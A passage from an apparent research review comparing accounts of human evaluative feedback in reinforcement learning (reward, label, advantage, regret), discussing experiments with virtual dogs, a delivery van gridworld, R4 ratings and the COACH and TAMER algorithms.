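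The reward and label accounts fail where feedback changes with the agent's history. The advantage account correctly predicts the direction of most of these changes but often predicts the wrong level of feedback. Counting the cells in each column would be misleading, because several rows come from the same few experiments and some findings are much firmer than others. The third row, for example, depends on a comparison between two separate groups of people.

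### A constant label plus a part that shrinks

One way to keep the strengths of both is to add them together:

feedback = b × label + k × advantage

The label is +1 for a right step and −1 for a wrong one. The weight b sets how much the label counts, and k sets how much the advantage counts. If b is positive, a trainer keeps rewarding a right step after its advantage has fallen to zero.

A constant added to the advantage would have to be positive for the perfect dog and negative for the dog that repeated its detour. The mixture also avoids this problem, because the label is positive for the perfect dog's correct steps and negative for the detour. But the mixture predicts the harshest punishment for a dog that has got worse, which the small experiment neither showed nor ruled out.

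In Ho and colleagues' longer experiment, the reward for a correct step by the virtual dog fell from 0.89 to 0.43, which we can again treat as the values for days 2 and 12. In the mixture, if trainers had known the dog's true chance of a mistake, the constant part would be 0.43 and the shrinking part would start at 0.46. The reward would then have fallen to 0.43 by day 5, when the dog became perfect. But the fitted line is still at about 0.75 that day, so the shrinking part must fall much more slowly than the real chance of a mistake.

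The second part could instead shrink by the same fraction every day, perhaps because trainers are slow to trust the dog. The table shows three versions that all start at 0.89 on day 2 and reach 0.43 on day 12.

| Constant part | Daily loss from the shrinking part | Reward on day 8 | Reward on day 12 | Reward on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 14% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
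| 0.40 | 24% | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

We therefore can't determine from the start and end values how large the constant part is, or whether there is one. The best available check is the 0.65 that trainers gave on day 8 of the shorter experiment. It is higher than all three predictions and closest to that of the version with no constant part. That dog became perfect a day later, which may have delayed the fall a little. Still, the data show no sign of the leveling off that a large constant part would produce. A 30-day experiment would easily distinguish the versions, though trainers might not be willing to continue that long.

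### Praise as information

On another account, trainers praise a step to tell the agent that the step is right, and praise it less once they think the agent knows this. This resembles Ho and colleagues' suggestion that feedback may depend partly on how competent the teacher believes the learner is. In their example, a teacher would be likely to respond negatively to a correct action only if they thought the learner was competent.

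This idea can explain the finding that contradicts all three simple accounts. A perfect dog's behavior stops changing, but its trainer can keep growing more confident that it has learned the way, so praise can keep falling. The idea may also explain the responses to the detour. A dog that has been walking through the green tiles still needs to learn to avoid them, so its trainer praises the detour. A dog that already avoids them needs to learn that the detour is too long, so its trainer scolds it, even if it usually takes that detour.

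But such an explanation is easy to construct afterwards, because we can choose what the trainer thinks the dog needs to know. It fits less well when we put numbers into it. Suppose that a trainer thinks the dog starts with even odds that a step is right, praises that step once a day, and gives a reward proportional to the dog's remaining doubt. If the dog trusted each praise to be correct 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier example with Advise, three praises would reduce its doubt to under 2 percent, and the reward should almost vanish within days. For the reward to fall only from 0.89 to 0.43 over ten days, the dog would have to trust each praise to be correct only about 53 percent of the time. Few people would bother to train a dog if they thought it trusted praise so little. Trainers may instead think that dogs forget and need reminding, but then we would need to add forgetting to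 the account and measure it separately.

To separate the informational account from the mixture, we need two agents that behave the same way but seem to know different things. Two groups of trainers could watch the same scripted dog leave the path on one step in five. One group would hear that the dog knows the way but sometimes can't resist the flowers, and the other would hear that it hasn't yet learned the way. The mixture predicts equal rewards for correct steps, because the dog's policy is the same in both cases. The informational account predicts smaller rewards for the dog that knows the way. Trainers might instead reward that dog more, to tempt it away from the flowers, which would suggest that they were using praise as an incentive.

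### Summed reward and regret

The nearest formal comparison concerns people's choices between two short stretches of behavior. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested two explanations of these choices in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The usual explanation is that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. The other is that they prefer the stretch with less regret, a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

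Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and receives a reward of −1 for every step. In one clip it drives two steps toward the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, which gives no reason to prefer either. But after the first clip the van can still finish with a total of −5, the best possible from its starting point, while after the second it can do no better than −9. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up paper, uses a similar pair of clips and suggests that most readers will prefer the one with less regret.

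In general, the regret of a stretch is

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)]

The sum covers every step, and the stars mean that the agent behaves perfectly from then on. Both models use the same S-shaped curve to turn the difference between two clips into a probability, so they predict that people will usually, but not always, choose the better clip.

Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk first learned the task by driving the van on a ten-by-ten grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost one or two for an ordinary move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions expressed these points as dollars. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

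| Model | Average prediction error (cross-entropy) | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The figures in the last column are converted from the published errors. Regret's lead looks small for a single choice, but over 1,812 choices it adds up to strong evidence, even allowing for repeated choices by the same person. Knox and colleagues tested the models on choices they had left out when setting each model's scale. When they held the difference in summed reward constant, people still preferred clips that left the van better placed. Neither model came close to predicting every choice, partly because the researchers had designed the task so that people would often struggle to find the best route.

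This result does not support the advantage account, because regret is the negative of the advantage under a perfect policy, not the agent's current one. In the garden example with values of 10, 6 and 0, the detour always has a regret of 4 and the flowerbed a regret of 10, whether the dog usually takes the path or tramples the flowers. Regret therefore gives each action a fixed number, as the reward account does, and works like a label that distinguishes small errors from large ones. The study shows that people judge decisions by more than the points they collect, but it gives no evidence that people compare an agent with its own past, because the clips didn't show the agent's earlier behavior.

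A choice between two clips is also a poor way to look for such a comparison. If both clips begin with a single action from the same state, the difference between their advantages is

[Q(s,a₁) − V(s)] − [Q(s,a₂) − V(s)] = Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)

When a trainer chooses between two actions in the same state, the baseline V(s) cancels out. A trainer who found both actions disappointing for such a capable agent would make the same choice as one who found both pleasantly surprising. Praise and punishment can reveal this difference because they have a zero point.

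### Steering people toward a model

People's choices also depend on how an experimenter asks for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an agent on people's judgments), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people follow one model or the other. They compared each intervention with a control group that judged clips in the usual way.

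| Intervention | People per group | Did choices move toward summed reward? | Did choices move toward regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
| Changing only the question | 9 | yes (p < 0.05) | not significantly |

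For the last intervention, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices a little toward summed reward, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In another version, where tunnels sent the van to a random place, a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up shifted their choices toward regret. Most of these groups were small, and the tests compared individual choices, not people, so the p-values probably make the effects look more certain than they are.

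People's choices may not have shifted much further toward regret because they already leaned that way. In the experiment with two games, regret fitted untrained people's choices better than summed reward fitted the choices of people trained to use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people.

These results make it harder to identify a single correct account of evaluative feedback. If a short lesson can change how people turn their judgments into choices, instructions can probably also change how they turn them into praise and punishment. The Tetris players gave less feedback when told to respond only if they felt it was necessary. A comparison of the accounts should therefore use more than one set of instructions and check whether the same account fits best each time. It should also use trainers who believe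 that an agent is learning from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments when they thought that a system would learn from their answers.

### Ratings of recorded behavior

Ratings have a zero point, or at least a top and a bottom, but recent work on ratings hasn't tested the accounts either. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that learns a reward function from ratings of short stretches of behavior. R4 was tried with eight people, who rated recordings of a simulated robot arm, a hopping robot or both. Seven rated the arm and six rated the hopper, with 100 ratings for each task. They could choose how many grades to use.

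The raters chose to use anywhere from 4 to 12 grades, and some used a grade only once. They also often gave different ratings to stretches of behavior that had earned similar scores in the simulation. Kharyal and colleagues infer from this that people value things the score leaves out. The same pattern would also appear if people rated inconsistently, or if their standard shifted with what they had just watched.

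The study can't distinguish these explanations because everyone rated a fixed set of recordings, with no agent learning from the ratings. The theory behind R4 also assumes that each person has one unchanging reward function and sorts behavior by it without error, yet Kharyal and colleagues expect standards to change in practice. When R4 learns during training, it starts with fine distinctions between poor performances and later merges them into a single low grade. They compare this to how people's internal standards change over time, citing research on patients' ratings of their own fatigue and quality of life. But they tested this part of the method only with simulated ratings calculated from the task's own score.

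Such a study would be informative with a small change: researchers could show recordings from throughout an agent's training to one group in their original order and to another in reverse. Each recording would follow worse behavior for the first group and better behavior for the second. Both groups should give the same ratings if people apply a fixed standard, but the first group should rate the middle recordings higher if people compare the agent with its recent behavior.

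Much current software would treat any such difference as noise. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains a model to predict the rating itself as a reward, using squared error. *MAVRL* (2026) combines ratings with demonstrations, choices between clips and "stops", in which a person halts the agent. Each type of feedback has its own likelihood formula, but all four use the same reward function. Because the method accepts any likelihood formula, researchers could add one in which ratings depend on the agent's current policy and test whether it predicts new ratings better than the existing one.

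### Why an algorithm's success is weak evidence about trainers

Researchers sometimes support an account of feedback by showing that an algorithm based on it learns well. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage, against TAMER and Q-learning on an eight-by-five grid. The agent had to get from one corner to another without crossing the six cells between them. A program supplied three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination of learner and feedback 99 times.

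| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the task only: +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell | learned fastest | sometimes failed | did badly until feedback could affect earlier steps |
| Fixed praise for every correct step | failed because of reward loops | did best | did nearly as well as TAMER |
| Advantage under the learner's current policy | still did badly in 14% of runs after 100 attempts | never improved in 29% of runs | did best |

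Each learner did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. The last row shows that COACH is a good choice if trainers give advantages, but MacGlashan and colleagues wrote the program to give advantages, and it could read the learner's exact policy. The middle row is more useful for interpreting COACH's success with people because it shows that COACH also learned well from fixed praise. If COACH learns well from a human trainer, that trainer may have been giving advantages or simply praising every correct step.

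The TAMER learner described earlier corrects its prediction toward each new piece of feedback. The published formula for the TAMER learner in this simulation instead adds feedback to a running total, so the failures in the last row may not occur in the standard version.

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a real robot, a TurtleBot with a camera, which chose a new movement about 30 times a second. It learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, it learned three of them. But the only trainer was the co-author who deliberately matched praise to the robot's progress.

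TAMER's main difficulty was forgetting. Suppose it predicts feedback of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, and the trainer then rewards it for staying with a +1. If TAMER moves its prediction halfway toward the new feedback, the value of staying drops to 2.5, and the robot starts moving forward even though it was just rewarded for staying. COACH avoids this problem with weaker praise because any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

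That is an advantage for COACH, but it doesn't depend on why the praise became weaker. TAMER would forget whether the trainer was tired, bored or had raised their standards, and COACH would cope in all three cases. COACH also had an advantage unrelated to the meaning of feedback, because the trainer's strongest reward, +4, could reinforce a long series of earlier movements. TAMER had no way to do this, which MacGlashan and colleagues give as the reason it failed at one of the two behaviors it couldn't learn.

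Bahrpeyma's review classifies methods of learning from human feedback by how they use it. TAMER replaces the task's reward with predicted feedback, while COACH uses feedback to adjust the policy. This is a sensible way to organize algorithms, but it doesn't show what trainers mean by their feedback. An algorithm can use feedback as an advantage even if the trainer meant it as a label.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed directly that a model can fit people's choices better and still produce a worse agent. When they taught people to choose by summed reward, the choices fitted that model much better than the control group's did, but an algorithm that assumed the model learned worse reward functions from them. In the experiment with two games, teaching people to choose by regret did not make their choices fit the regret model any better, yet the reward functions learned from those choices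 were better.

The researchers attribute the first result to a weakness of summed reward. If the van loses one point per step, it should hurry to its destination, but if it gains one point per step, it should drive around forever. Adding two points to every step turns the first case into the second, yet it raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people who choose between them by summed reward make the same choices either way. An algorithm can therefore predict those choices perfectly and still learn a reward that keeps the van from ever arriving.
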